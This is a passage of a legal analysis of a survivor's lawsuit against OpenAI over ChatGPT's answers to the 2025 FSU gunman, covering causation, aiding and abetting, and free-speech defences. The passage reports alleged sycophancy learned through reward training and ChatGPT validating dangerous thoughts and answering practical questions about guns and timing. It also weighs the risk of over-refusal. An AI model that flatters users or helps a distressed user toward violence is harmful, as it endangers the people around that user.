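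| "squeezed"; "just not the best way to do it" | Gourley | *Washington Post*, an unnamed member of the preparedness team | Tests before the May 2024 launch |
| The launch party; "We basically failed at the process" | Gourley, Lines | *Washington Post*, an unnamed source | The same tests |
| Safety taking "a backseat to shiny products" | Mall, Lines | Leike's posts, 17 May 2024 | OpenAI's priorities in general |
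| "confused where sam got that impression" | Mall | *New Yorker* | Safety approval for GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model |
| "overly supportive but disingenuous" | Mall, Lines | OpenAI, 29 April 2025 | An update to GPT-4o |
| "wrong call" | Mall | OpenAI, 2 May 2025 | The same update |

The first two entries are good evidence that the launch was rushed. GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the *Post* reported that employees had complained about the timetable. But the preparedness team member who used the word "squeezed" also told the paper that a week had been enough to complete the tests. The sources were anonymous, so Gourley will need to find them, or the documents behind their remarks, before trial.

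The purpose of the tests matters more. The preparedness team looked for catastrophic risks: help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion, and models acting on their own. Those risks did not include a student asking about a shotgun. Even if the team had spent three months testing GPT-4o and learned a lot about it, they might not have found out how it would answer Ikner.

Testing also took place outside that week. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a safety report from August 2024, describes more than a hundred outside testers who worked on versions of the model from early March to late June and looked at violent content, among other things. Some of this work took place after the launch, which is a criticism in itself, but the phrase "months of safety testing into a single week" presents one part of the process as all of it.

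The launch is even less relevant under strict liability, because a maker is liable for a defective product even if it tested the product for years. In a negligence claim, Gourley could most obviously say that OpenAI skipped testing with conversations that mix despair, guns and a named place.

### What OpenAI changed in the Model Spec

Mall alleges that OpenAI used the Model Spec to soften ChatGPT's refusals around "dangerous content." She does not say what that content is, though she adds that later revisions narrowed the list of forbidden topics. Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, are more specific. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes two changes.

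They say that before May 2024, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse outright when a user asked about self-harm. Under the new document, ChatGPT was supposed to stay in the conversation and give such users "a space" in which to "feel heard". On 12 February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instead told ChatGPT to "take extra care in risky situations".

Both changes concern suicide. Neither shows that OpenAI relaxed its rules on violence against other people, so they do not support an argument that an older ChatGPT would have refused to discuss a shooting at FSU. They are somewhat relevant to Ikner's suicidal remarks, but it is only a guess that a flat refusal would have helped him more than the advice to see a counsellor.

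The February revision may help Gourley in a way that Mall does not mention. According to the Raines, it also included an instruction for ChatGPT to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". OpenAI had published that standard two months before the attack. If ChatGPT kept answering Ikner that morning without addressing why he was asking, Gourley can argue that it fell short of what OpenAI had told the public to expect.

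### How approval turns into flattery

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers use those choices to train a second program, called a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly.

Chatbots learn to flatter because people tend to like flattery. Suppose that raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55 times out of 100. In the usual method, the gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(55/45), or about 0.2. That gap is small, but training keeps pushing the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers, so a slight preference among raters can produce a strong tendency to flatter unless something else in the score offsets it.

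Developers reward models for following safety rules, which usually limits how far the models pursue other rewards. The article Mall quotes is therefore wrong to describe models as maximising reward "with no restrictions". Sycophancy is a fault in the balance between these rewards. Mall's comparison with a dial that OpenAI's engineers can turn up or down is fair up to a point, but they have sometimes turned it unintentionally.

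The research Mall cites is a 2025 paper by a Stanford group including Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The researchers gave eleven models, including GPT-4o, descriptions of things people had done and compared the replies with human judgements. The models endorsed the user's conduct about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of the cases taken from an internet forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

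This is good evidence that sycophancy is real, that it affects what people intend to do, and that companies have a commercial reason to tolerate it. It is not evidence about violence, because falling out with a friend is very different from shooting strangers.

Sycophancy may also not be the right word for what Gourley describes. WFSU explains her allegation as ChatGPT giving the gunman desirable answers instead of intervening or flagging the conversation. In the Stanford study, the word means telling someone he is right. A chatbot that tells a user when a building is busy is complying with a request, not flattering him, and a blunt and disagreeable chatbot might have given the same hours.

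The claim in the Soelberg case is stronger. His estate alleges that ChatGPT agreed with his belief that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him, so the flattery itself supplied the motive. With Ikner, by contrast, ChatGPT was friendly about his loneliness and his haircuts. In Mall's most political example, it told Ikner that the Columbine gunmen were not terrorists "per se", a defensible answer to a question about definitions.

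### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so flattering that users mocked it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. The shooting was on 17 April, so the update cannot have affected any of ChatGPT's answers to Ikner.

Mall's complaint obscures this. She quotes OpenAI's description of "last week's GPT‑4o update" without pointing out that the update came after the attack, although she notes that Altman posted about the problem eleven days after the attack. She also says that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite testers' concerns that its behaviour felt off, but those testers were talking about the April update, not the original model. At one point she has the events backwards, writing that OpenAI went back to an earlier version that was overly flattering, when it went back because the new version was overly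 flattering. The Lines complaint quotes the remark about "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies as though it described GPT-4o in general.

Worse for the plaintiffs, the version OpenAI restored, whose behaviour it called "more balanced", was presumably the one in use on 17 April, or something close to it. A jury that accepts the withdrawal as proof that the update was defective may also take the restoration as a sign that the earlier version was not defective.

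Gourley can still make part of the argument. Altman wrote that "the last couple" of updates had made the personality too sycophantic, and the earlier one came out in late March, three weeks before the attack. OpenAI also admitted on 2 May that its pre-release checks had included no specific test for sycophancy. That must also have been true of the version Ikner used, assuming he used GPT-4o. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, six days before the FSU shooting, so the withdrawn update cannot explain his conversations either. His parents quote ChatGPT telling him that his thinking "makes sense in its own dark way". If his parents prove that exchange, it will show that GPT-4o was validating a user's dangerous thoughts before the update that made the problem widely known.

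### The safer designs

Under *Aubin*, Gourley does not have to propose a better chatbot design, but she would be unwise to go to trial without one. Mall proposes nine improvements in her strict liability count: stronger refusals, detection of a user's intent, analysis of risks that build up over time, human review, account suspension, escalation, crisis intervention, limits on answers about weapons, and less sycophancy.

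OpenAI's staff handle review, suspension and escalation after ChatGPT has answered. These may well be reasonable precautions, but they are hard to fit into a claim about a product's design, and when Gourley relies on them she makes ChatGPT sound more like a service.

A ban on answers about weapons would be simple to build and would have covered the last question Ikner asked. But it would give the public little protection, because manuals and videos supply the same information. It would also stop ChatGPT from giving some safety advice, such as telling a new owner how to unload a gun.

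OpenAI could have made ChatGPT less sycophantic, since it did so within days once users complained. Mall also cites research by Anthropic, a rival company, on steering traits such as sycophancy inside a model, but it was published in August 2025, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI could have done in April. Even a less flattering ChatGPT would probably have answered the practical questions in much the same way.

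The remaining option is for ChatGPT to refuse questions based on what the user has already said. It would still explain shotguns to hunters, but if a user had just talked about suicide and asked about a shooting on his campus, it would stop and ask what was wrong. Harmless users would lose almost nothing. If Ikner asked his questions in one chat, ChatGPT already had the earlier messages, so this design required no new technology. OpenAI can argue that models of that period were bad at inferring intent and that a determined user would open a new chat. Gourley will need an expert to answer the first argument, ideally by running the logged messages through the April 2025 version of GPT-4o with a stricter instruction and showing the jury how it replies.

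## Did ChatGPT help cause the attack?

Gourley has to show that Ikner probably would not have shot her if ChatGPT had stopped and asked him what was wrong, which is a question of fact. She also has to persuade the court that OpenAI should be held responsible for a crime that someone else chose to commit, which is partly a judgement about fairness.

### Florida's tests

Under Florida's standard jury instructions, negligence is a legal cause of an injury if it contributes substantially to the injury, so that the injury would not have happened "but for" the negligence. It need not be the only cause. Under the same instructions, another person's later act does not excuse the defendant if that act, or the injury that followed, was reasonably foreseeable.

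To meet the "but for" test, a plaintiff must show that the harm probably would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In *Gooding v. University Hospital Building* (1984), a man died of a ruptured aneurysm after emergency staff failed to examine him properly. An expert testified that the staff had been careless, but not that prompt treatment would probably have saved him, and the Florida Supreme Court ruled for the hospital. Gourley will lose for the same reason if her experts can say only that a better chatbot might have stopped the attack.

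The test does help her in one respect, because it concerns her injury and not the attack as a whole. If Ikner would have attacked on another day without ChatGPT, she might not have been nearby.

### Guns, crowds and publicity

Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* asserts that without ChatGPT, Ikner would have been "wholly incapable" of identifying his guns and learning to use them. This is hard to believe, because Ikner got both guns from his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. Mall's own account of the attack further weakens the claim. The shotgun Ikner asked ChatGPT about three minutes beforehand failed to fire, so the answer did not contribute to anyone's gunshot wound.

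The gunman fired the shots with the pistol, which he had also asked ChatGPT about that morning. Those answers matter more, but Gourley would need evidence that the gunman could not have fired the pistol without them. The manufacturer's manual covers the basics, and the gunman's family may know whether he had used a pistol before.

ChatGPT's answer about the student union is a little more useful to Joshi because there is some evidence that Ikner used it. According to Joshi's *Complaint*, he waited in the parking garage until the start of the busy period ChatGPT had given him. He may have been timing the attack, or he may still have been deciding whether to go through with it. But Martin reported that the attack took place on a weekday just before lunchtime, near a building with food and shops, and an FSU student would know when other students eat without asking a chatbot.

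If ChatGPT's answer moved the attack by even half an hour, it may have put Gourley in the gunman's path. That would be more than a coincidence of timing, since the question is worrying because of the danger to people in a crowd. She would still have to prove that he would have picked another time without the answer, and lunchtime is an obvious choice even without ChatGPT.

The answers about publicity could not have helped Ikner carry out the attack. At most, they made the attack more attractive to someone who wanted attention. It is common knowledge that a shooting at a large university makes the national news, and Ikner had discussed the 2014 shooting at FSU a month earlier. No published account describes him changing his plans after reading these answers.

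### Facts that anyone could look up

OpenAI says publicly that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage anything illegal. In its full statement, quoted in *Family of FSU shooting victim files lawsuit alleging ChatGPT helped shooter* (Zaru, 2026), the company adds that hundreds of millions of people use this "general-purpose tool" every day for legitimate purposes.

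This position combines two arguments. One is that providing facts is not wrongful, which concerns duty and carelessness. The other is that Ikner would have found the same facts elsewhere, which concerns causation.

In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, an opinion column in the magazine *Reason*, Brown (2026) argues that people have harmless reasons for asking such questions. She also calls it "silly" to think that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT, because, she says, a basic internet search would have given him everything he learned from it.

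The plaintiffs reply that ChatGPT is not a search engine. Joshi alleges that it accepted Ikner's framing, elaborated on it and asked follow-up questions to keep him engaged. A search engine lists pages that other people wrote, while ChatGPT wrote an answer for him and could draw on his earlier messages, at least within a single chat. A tailored answer to someone who has just talked about suicide and a shooting on his campus is much harder to defend than a page of search results.

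But that reply is about carelessness and barely addresses the causation argument. If a librarian hands a gun manual to a plainly distraught patron, the librarian may be at fault. But if the patron would otherwise have taken the same manual from the next shelf, the librarian's fault didn't affect the outcome. Gourley needs to argue that a refusal would have done more than withhold the facts, for example by making the shooter stop and think.

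Brown argues that a refusal does not stop a motivated criminal. That is true of a determined one, but whether Ikner was determined is disputed. He had been suicidal for more than a year, and suicidal people do not always look for another way when they are stopped. Richard Seiden's 1978 study followed 515 people whom the authorities had stopped from killing themselves at the Golden Gate Bridge. More than nine in ten were still alive years later or had died of natural causes. An attack on other people may be different, since it often takes more planning, and physically restraining someone is a far stronger intervention than declining to answer a question. Still, the study is some reason not to assume that Ikner would have gone ahead whatever ChatGPT did.

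### Did months of affirmation move him to act?

According to Gourley's complaint, artificial intelligence fed the gunman's delusions and violence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Again Over ChatGPT's Role In FSU Shooting*). Joshi makes the argument more fully. She alleges that ChatGPT befriended a lonely young man, gained his trust and agreed that he was sane and rational, and that this "emboldened" him to turn to violence.

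If that is true, the public-information argument fails, because Ikner could have had a year of friendly conversation only with a chatbot or another person. He could easily have found the other kinds of alleged help elsewhere.

The claim that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner has the least evidence. Joshi writes cautiously that the relationship "appears to have" emboldened him and that ChatGPT provided "what he viewed as encouragement". FOX 35 Orlando reported that it was unclear whether, or how much, the chatbot's responses had influenced Ikner.

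Ikner's violence has other possible explanations. He reportedly took part in online hate groups, and a political group at his previous college removed him. OpenAI can argue that people and websites with openly violent views are more likely to have influenced him than a chatbot that helped with his homework.

Joshi's best evidence that ChatGPT influenced Ikner may be her claim that it helped him decide to go to FSU. Someone who lets a chatbot help him choose a university may listen to it about other things. However, ChatGPT also advised him to see a therapist. If he ignored that, OpenAI will say that he took its advice only when it suited him.

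This theory does not fit well with the account of Joshi's own lawyer, Bakari Sellers, because he describes Ikner as seeking help with an attack, which people usually do after deciding to carry one out. Sellers told ABC News that Ikner used ChatGPT as a "co-conspirator" and "a resource to carry out mass murder", Zaru reported.

### What a better response would have changed

Causation also depends on what Gourley says OpenAI should have done, because she has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had done it.

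| What OpenAI could have done | How it might have spared Gourley | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Made ChatGPT refuse the practical questions | Delay or discouragement | He could have found the facts elsewhere |
| Made ChatGPT stop and ask what was wrong | An interruption while he was still undecided | Nobody knows how he would have reacted |
| Suspended his account that morning | An interruption, and no further answers | He already had access to the guns and could have used another chatbot |
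| Called the police after the 9:27 exchanges | Officers might have found him before he attacked | Review, identification and a police response would all have had to fit into two and a half hours |

The survivor's claim that OpenAI should have called the police is the most likely to satisfy the but-for test, because officers can physically stop a gunman. But it depends on a duty to report Ikner, which is her weakest argument about duty. Her claim that OpenAI carelessly built a chatbot that would answer him is much stronger on duty, but it is open to the objection that he could have looked up everything ChatGPT told him.

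Gourley must prove duty and causation under the same theory. If OpenAI had no duty to call the police, it makes no difference that a call would have saved her. Her best compromise is probably to argue that ChatGPT should have been designed to stop and ask what was wrong. That could plausibly have affected a suicidal user in a way that a bare refusal would not, but on the published evidence she could not show that it would probably have worked.

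### Does the crime break the chain?

OpenAI will argue that even if ChatGPT helped, Ikner's decision to shoot people was a "superseding cause", an independent act that relieves earlier wrongdoers of liability. The court in *James v. Meow Media* accepted this argument too, holding that Michael Carneal's deliberate violence broke the chain of causation between the games and the deaths.

Florida law is less favourable to defendants. *Holley v. Mt. Zion Terrace Apartments* (1980) concerned the murder of a tenant whose landlord had allegedly neglected security. An appeal court held that a crime cannot break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. Gourley can use the same reasoning, because the reason for a chatbot to refuse to answer a suicidal user's questions about guns and a campus shooting is that he might be about to shoot someone.

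She would still have to show that the crime was foreseeable. The Florida Supreme Court gave three ways to do this in *Gibson v. Avis Rent-A-Car* (1980), a case about a road accident. A plaintiff can show that the legislature named the type of harm in a statute, that the defendant knew similar conduct had led to it before, or that the harm had happened so often that anyone would expect it.

No statute names this harm, and attacks by chatbot users were not common by April 2025, so Gourley should try to show what OpenAI knew. On 1 January 2025 a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police announced a few days later that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had given him publicly available information, much as it says about Ikner. The company therefore knew more than three months before the FSU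 shooting that police had linked its product to a violent attack. A jury could reasonably treat that attack as a warning, even though a single case does not establish a pattern.

Justice Kogan wrote in *McCain* that proximate cause is for the jury to decide unless no reasonable person could find it, so the shooter's intervening crime is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Gourley is more likely to lose on the simpler question of whether ChatGPT's answers made any difference to the attack.

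### Aiding and abetting

Mall also accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting Ikner's battery, the legal term for a harmful physical attack. This claim requires that someone committed a wrong, that the defendant knew about it, and that the defendant gave substantial help. Gourley might not make the same claim, since the two women have different lawyers.

In the leading modern case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Facebook, Google and Twitter had aided an Islamic State attack. A gunman had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on 1 January 2017, and relatives of one victim sued the companies under a federal anti-terrorism statute. They alleged that the companies knew the group was using their sites to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove it. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation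 in the wrong. The companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user, and failing to remove it did not amount to joining in its attack.

*Taamneh* interprets a federal statute, so it does not control a claim under Florida law. But Thomas based his reasoning on general principles of injury law, and a judge in Tallahassee will probably follow it.

Gourley's facts are stronger than the Istanbul family's on the question of help. The social networks hosted other people's posts and recommended them automatically, whereas ChatGPT wrote its answers for Ikner, including some about the guns he took to the campus. The same doubts as before apply to whether that help was substantial. Mall also counts OpenAI's failure to alert the authorities as help, but under *Taamneh* inaction rarely qualifies unless the defendant had a separate duty to act.

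The bigger problem is knowledge, although a helper does not need to know every detail of the crime. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), which Thomas discussed at length, a federal appeals court held Linda Hamilton liable for a killing that her partner committed during a burglary. She was not there and had not planned it, but she had kept the books for his trade in stolen goods and knew he was up to something illegal. No evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI knew before the attack that Ikner was up to something illegal.

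### Does a company know what only its software has read?

Mall relies on the chat logs to prove that OpenAI knew. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. But software is not an employee, and no Florida court appears to have decided whether a company counts as knowing what only a chatbot has processed.

The argument for treating what Ikner told ChatGPT as something OpenAI knew is about fairness. If OpenAI had paid a person to answer Ikner's questions, that person's knowledge would have counted as the company's. It seems odd that a company could escape responsibility by giving the same job to a machine, particularly one that responds to what users tell it.

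The opposing argument is that processing a sentence is different from being aware of what it means for someone's safety. If every message on its servers counted, OpenAI would know the secrets of hundreds of millions of people, and "actual knowledge" would cover almost everything. Singapore's highest court took a narrower approach in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades between computer programs, by looking at what the programmer had known rather than what the program had processed. Under that approach, OpenAI would know about the general dangers its engineers understood, but not Ikner's plans. The ruling has no authority in Florida, and it concerned programs that, unlike a chatbot, always give the same output for the same input.

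Banks are a closer comparison, since they also hold vast records of what their customers do. In *Lawrence v. Bank of America* (2012), a federal appeals court considered a claim under Florida law by victims of a fraudulent investment scheme. It held that unusual transactions might show that the bank should have known about the fraud, but not that it actually knew. Ikner's questions are similar evidence. Even someone who had read all of them would have suspected an attack without knowing about it, because Ikner apparently never said he was planning one.

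Joshi has claimed that OpenAI "knew this would happen" (Martin, *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*, 2026). If she means that the company expected some user to commit a crime one day, that would help show foreseeability but not aiding and abetting, which requires more than general awareness that some customers will misuse a product. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers aided traffickers by supplying dealers they knew to be breaking the law.

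Mall's alternative is wilful blindness, which the law treats as knowledge. The Supreme Court's usual test, from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), requires a defendant to believe that a fact is probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that runs software to find dangerous users is doing roughly the opposite. Mall says that at a meeting in the summer of 2025, staff identified about ten users who had discussed extreme violence, and senior leaders decided not to report most of them. She concedes that the meeting took place after the FSU shooting, and leaders who discuss specific users are not avoiding the facts, even if they make a bad decision.

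The aiding-and-abetting claim would be stronger if OpenAI's software had flagged Ikner before the attack, and stronger still if an employee had opened the flag. Otherwise, the claim will probably fail, and Gourley loses little if she left it out.

### The evidence that could settle it

Ikner could give the most direct evidence of what influenced him, but he is unlikely to testify before his criminal trial and would be an unreliable witness. He faces the death penalty, which gives him a strong reason to say that a chatbot pushed him into the attack, and his lawyers have already cited concerns about his mental health when asking for a delay.

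The evidence on his devices should be more reliable. If he looked up the same things on search engines or watched videos about the guns, ChatGPT's answers were probably redundant. If he relied on ChatGPT alone, Gourley can argue that he trusted it in a way he did not trust other sources. A note or plan from before March 2025 would damage her case, because it would suggest that he had decided to attack before most of the conversations she complains about.

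The timing of his preparations also matters. Investigators may know when he took the guns and put them in the car. If he did that before the 9:27 exchanges, he had probably already made up his mind, and the later answers could have affected only the details. If he did it later, the conversation may have had more influence. His phone should also show what he was doing in the parking garage, where the plaintiffs believe he was still using ChatGPT.

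ChatGPT sometimes refused the shooter's requests, as when it broke off the sexual role-play, so the chat logs can help show what a refusal on 17 April would have done. Gourley's lawyers should find every refusal and see what he did next. If he usually dropped the subject, she has real evidence that a refusal that day might have stopped him. If he reworded the request until he got an answer, or went elsewhere for it, OpenAI has the stronger argument.

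## Do free speech or Section 230 protect OpenAI?

Gourley could prove that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the attack and still lose, because a federal defence can defeat a claim under Florida law. The two obvious defences are free speech and Section 230, and OpenAI has apparently raised the first. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reported that Joshi had told the court the company could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. She would have had little reason to argue this unless OpenAI had invoked the First Amendment. She was probably answering the motion that Law360 had reported about two weeks earlier.

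There is no similar sign that OpenAI has relied on Section 230. Joshi and Mall both argue against it in their complaints, but only in anticipation of a defence. Law360, Field and Mathur-Ashton do not mention it in their brief news summaries of OpenAI's motions. OpenAI may have made the argument elsewhere in its filings, or may make it later. Doing so would be slightly embarrassing, since Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for tools like ChatGPT.

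### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

OpenAI can raise the First Amendment as a defense if ChatGPT's answers are protected speech. The amendment restricts the government, and Gourley is a private person, but the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a state also restricts speech when its courts award damages for it.

OpenAI is the most obvious candidate for the speaker because it trained the model and decided what ChatGPT should refuse. The Supreme Court has held that video games are protected speech, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it said that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be too. But nobody at OpenAI chose the words Ikner read. Justice Barrett similarly questioned in *Moody* whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI system.

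OpenAI has itself suggested that the user is the speaker. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued the company in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely accused him of embezzlement. OpenAI won in May 2025, partly because the journalist who saw the accusation had not believed it. In that case, OpenAI called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" and cited its terms of use, which make users responsible for the output, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024). That description suits someone who asks ChatGPT to write a letter, but not Ikner, who was asking it questions.

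ChatGPT's answers may also have no speaker, because a language model generates text without anyone intending to say it. OpenAI could still rely on its users' right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist literature from abroad, without asking whether the foreign senders had any rights. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a similar argument about access to chatbots. This is probably OpenAI's best argument, because the company would not have to show that ChatGPT expresses its views. But it is more convincing for the millions of people with innocent questions than for a user who has just asked about a shooting on his own campus.

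### What Judge Conway held, and what came later

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in Orlando over her son's suicide. The company defended itself by citing both its own speech and its users' rights. In a motion quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, it argued that her claims would "impose liability for expressive content".

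In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its app with video games and other protected media, and she wanted it to explain what made them alike. She wrote, in a passage quoted by Legal Newsline, that the company had not explained why "words strung together" by a language model were speech.

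Free-speech advocates criticised Judge Conway's ruling. FIRE, a civil liberties group, calls her analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong. The critics have a point, because people read a chatbot's sentences for their meaning, as they do a book's. Still, Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech, and AP's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* describes the defence as failing "at least for now". The parties in *Garcia* settled in January 2026.

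Later rulings have dealt with related issues but haven't answered this question. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false accusations by its chatbot Bard. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), she said the case might eventually raise new issues about AI, but ordinary defamation law was enough for now. Gourley can cite her decision as an example of a company facing liability for what its chatbot writes. But the decision carries limited weight in Tallahassee because Delaware uses an easier pleading test than the federal one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that plaintiffs there only have to plead a "conceivable" claim.

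In August a federal judge in California, Edward Davila, refused to block a state law on addictive social media feeds. He reasoned that feeds reflect users' interests rather than express the platforms' own views, according to the second part of Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*. Gourley could argue the same about a chatbot that adapts to its user. But ChatGPT writes sentences, which look much more like speech than a feed's arrangement of other people's posts.

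No court appears to have made a final ruling on whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. The judge in Tallahassee could avoid that question by assuming it does, then asking whether the amendment would still allow liability. Courts have been answering the second question for older media since the 1970s.

### Television, a gun for hire and a murder manual

In 1977 Ronny Zamora, aged 15, shot and killed his 83-year-old neighbour in Miami Beach. He and his parents sued the three national television networks, alleging that years of violent programmes had made him addicted to violence and indifferent to it. A federal judge in Miami dismissed the suit in *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), relying on both Florida negligence law and the First Amendment. The family had not identified any programme that led to the killing, and the judge saw no workable way for broadcasters to protect themselves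 against the rare viewer who might react as Zamora had.

Joshi's claim that months of friendly conversation emboldened Ikner is open to much the same objection. Gourley can avoid most of it by suing over specific answers from one morning.

*Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992) matters more, because it comes from the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the judge in Tallahassee. In 1985 *Soldier of Fortune* magazine ran a classified ad headed "Gun for hire", in which a self-described professional mercenary offered to consider all jobs. A businessman answered it and arranged the murder of his business partner, Richard Braun. The gunman killed Braun at his home near Atlanta and wounded his 16-year-old son, Michael. Braun's sons sued the magazine and won about $4.4 million.

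The appeals court upheld the judgment. It held that a publisher can be liable for negligently running an advertisement if a substantial danger to the public is apparent from the text alone. Another appeals court had reached the opposite result in 1989, in a case about a different killing and another advertisement in the same magazine. That advertisement offered former Marines for "high risk assignments", which could have meant lawful work.

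Michael Braun's position was close to Gourley's. He survived a shooting and sued a company for publishing words that had helped bring it about.

The murder manual led to *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), another federal appeals case. In 1993, James Perry killed three people in Maryland after a man hired him to murder the man's ex-wife and the couple's disabled son. Perry had followed a book for contract killers, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting. Paladin conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended to help criminals commit murder, but argued that the First Amendment still protected the book. The court disagreed and sent the case back for trial, and Paladin settled in 1999.

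| Case | Speech | What made it dangerous | What the company knew or intended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zamora* | Years of television | Nothing the family could identify | No particular danger | Suit dismissed |
| *Braun* | One advertisement | Its wording | Should have seen the danger in the text | Magazine liable |
| *Rice* | One book | Detailed help with murder | Conceded that it meant to help criminals | Sent back for trial |
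| Gourley, on the plaintiffs' account | Answers to one user | The answers, read with his earlier messages | Should have seen the danger in the conversation | Undecided |

OpenAI can also quote *Rice* in its defense, because the court said the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability when a publisher merely foresaw, or even knew, that someone could misuse its information. Paladin's concession went well beyond foresight or knowledge, and nothing comparable has emerged about OpenAI. According to CNA's *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* (2026), OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence", which is close to the opposite of Paladin's stated aim.

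It would also be hard for Gourley to argue that ChatGPT incited the attack. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the First Amendment protects even a call for violence unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. None of ChatGPT's published answers calls for violence.

### Answers written for one user

This leaves *Braun* as her best precedent, and the outcome under it may depend on how much of Ikner's chat history the judge considers. If Ikner asked his last questions in one chat, the warning signs were in the text ChatGPT was responding to. If he used several chats, finding the pattern would have required searching his history, which looks more like the investigation that *Braun* does not require.

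OpenAI can also argue that *Braun* does not apply because it concerned a commercial advertisement, which gets less protection than other speech. An answer about a building is not an advertisement, even if the user pays for a subscription. For ordinary speech, OpenAI may argue that carelessness is not enough for liability. It could cite *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court required at least recklessness before a state can punish someone for making threats.

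Gourley has a good answer to the concern behind many of these cases that liability would deprive innocent people of information. OpenAI can refuse one user and answer the same question for the next, whereas a publisher has to sell a book to everyone or stop selling it. If OpenAI's duty covered only users who had shown several warning signs, nearly everyone else would keep their access.

OpenAI can reply that if every mistake might cost it millions, it would refuse harmless requests along with dangerous ones. It earns almost nothing from a single answer, so the cheapest response to the threat of a lawsuit is to refuse whenever a sad user mentions a gun. Novelists and unhappy hunters would then be denied information that they too have a right to receive. That harm justifies requiring a high degree of danger before allowing liability, but it does not justify protecting every answer regardless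 of what the user has said.

### Joshi's reply that she is suing over conduct

Joshi's argument that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct is strongest for conduct that involved no communication with Ikner. Cutting a safety test short, failing to send a conversation to a reviewer, and leaving an account open are not speech. A court could hold OpenAI liable for these without finding fault with anything ChatGPT wrote.

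The problem for Gourley is that her case depends on ChatGPT's answers. Her best claim, that ChatGPT should have refused to answer or asked what was wrong, is partly a complaint about what it said, whether or not she calls the fault a design defect.

In June 2026, a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube. The judge distinguished *Moody* because the harm had come from the platforms' design features and not their content, Mondaq reported. Gourley cannot easily apply that reasoning to ChatGPT's answers. Meta has said it expects an appeal court to overturn the ruling.

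The survivor could argue that OpenAI already restricts what ChatGPT will say about violence, so a court would be judging how carefully the company applied its own safeguards. That makes liability seem less intrusive, but it doesn't resolve the free speech question, because newspapers also decide what not to print and would object if a court made those decisions for them.

### What Section 230 requires

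Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, mainly so that websites could host and moderate other people's posts without becoming liable for them. Courts generally require a defendant to show that:

1. it provides or uses an "interactive computer service";
2. the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information; and
3. someone else provided that information.

ChatGPT is an online service, so OpenAI should easily meet the first requirement. The requirement that someone else authored the content is much harder to meet. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so a company can lose its protection if it co-authored the content.

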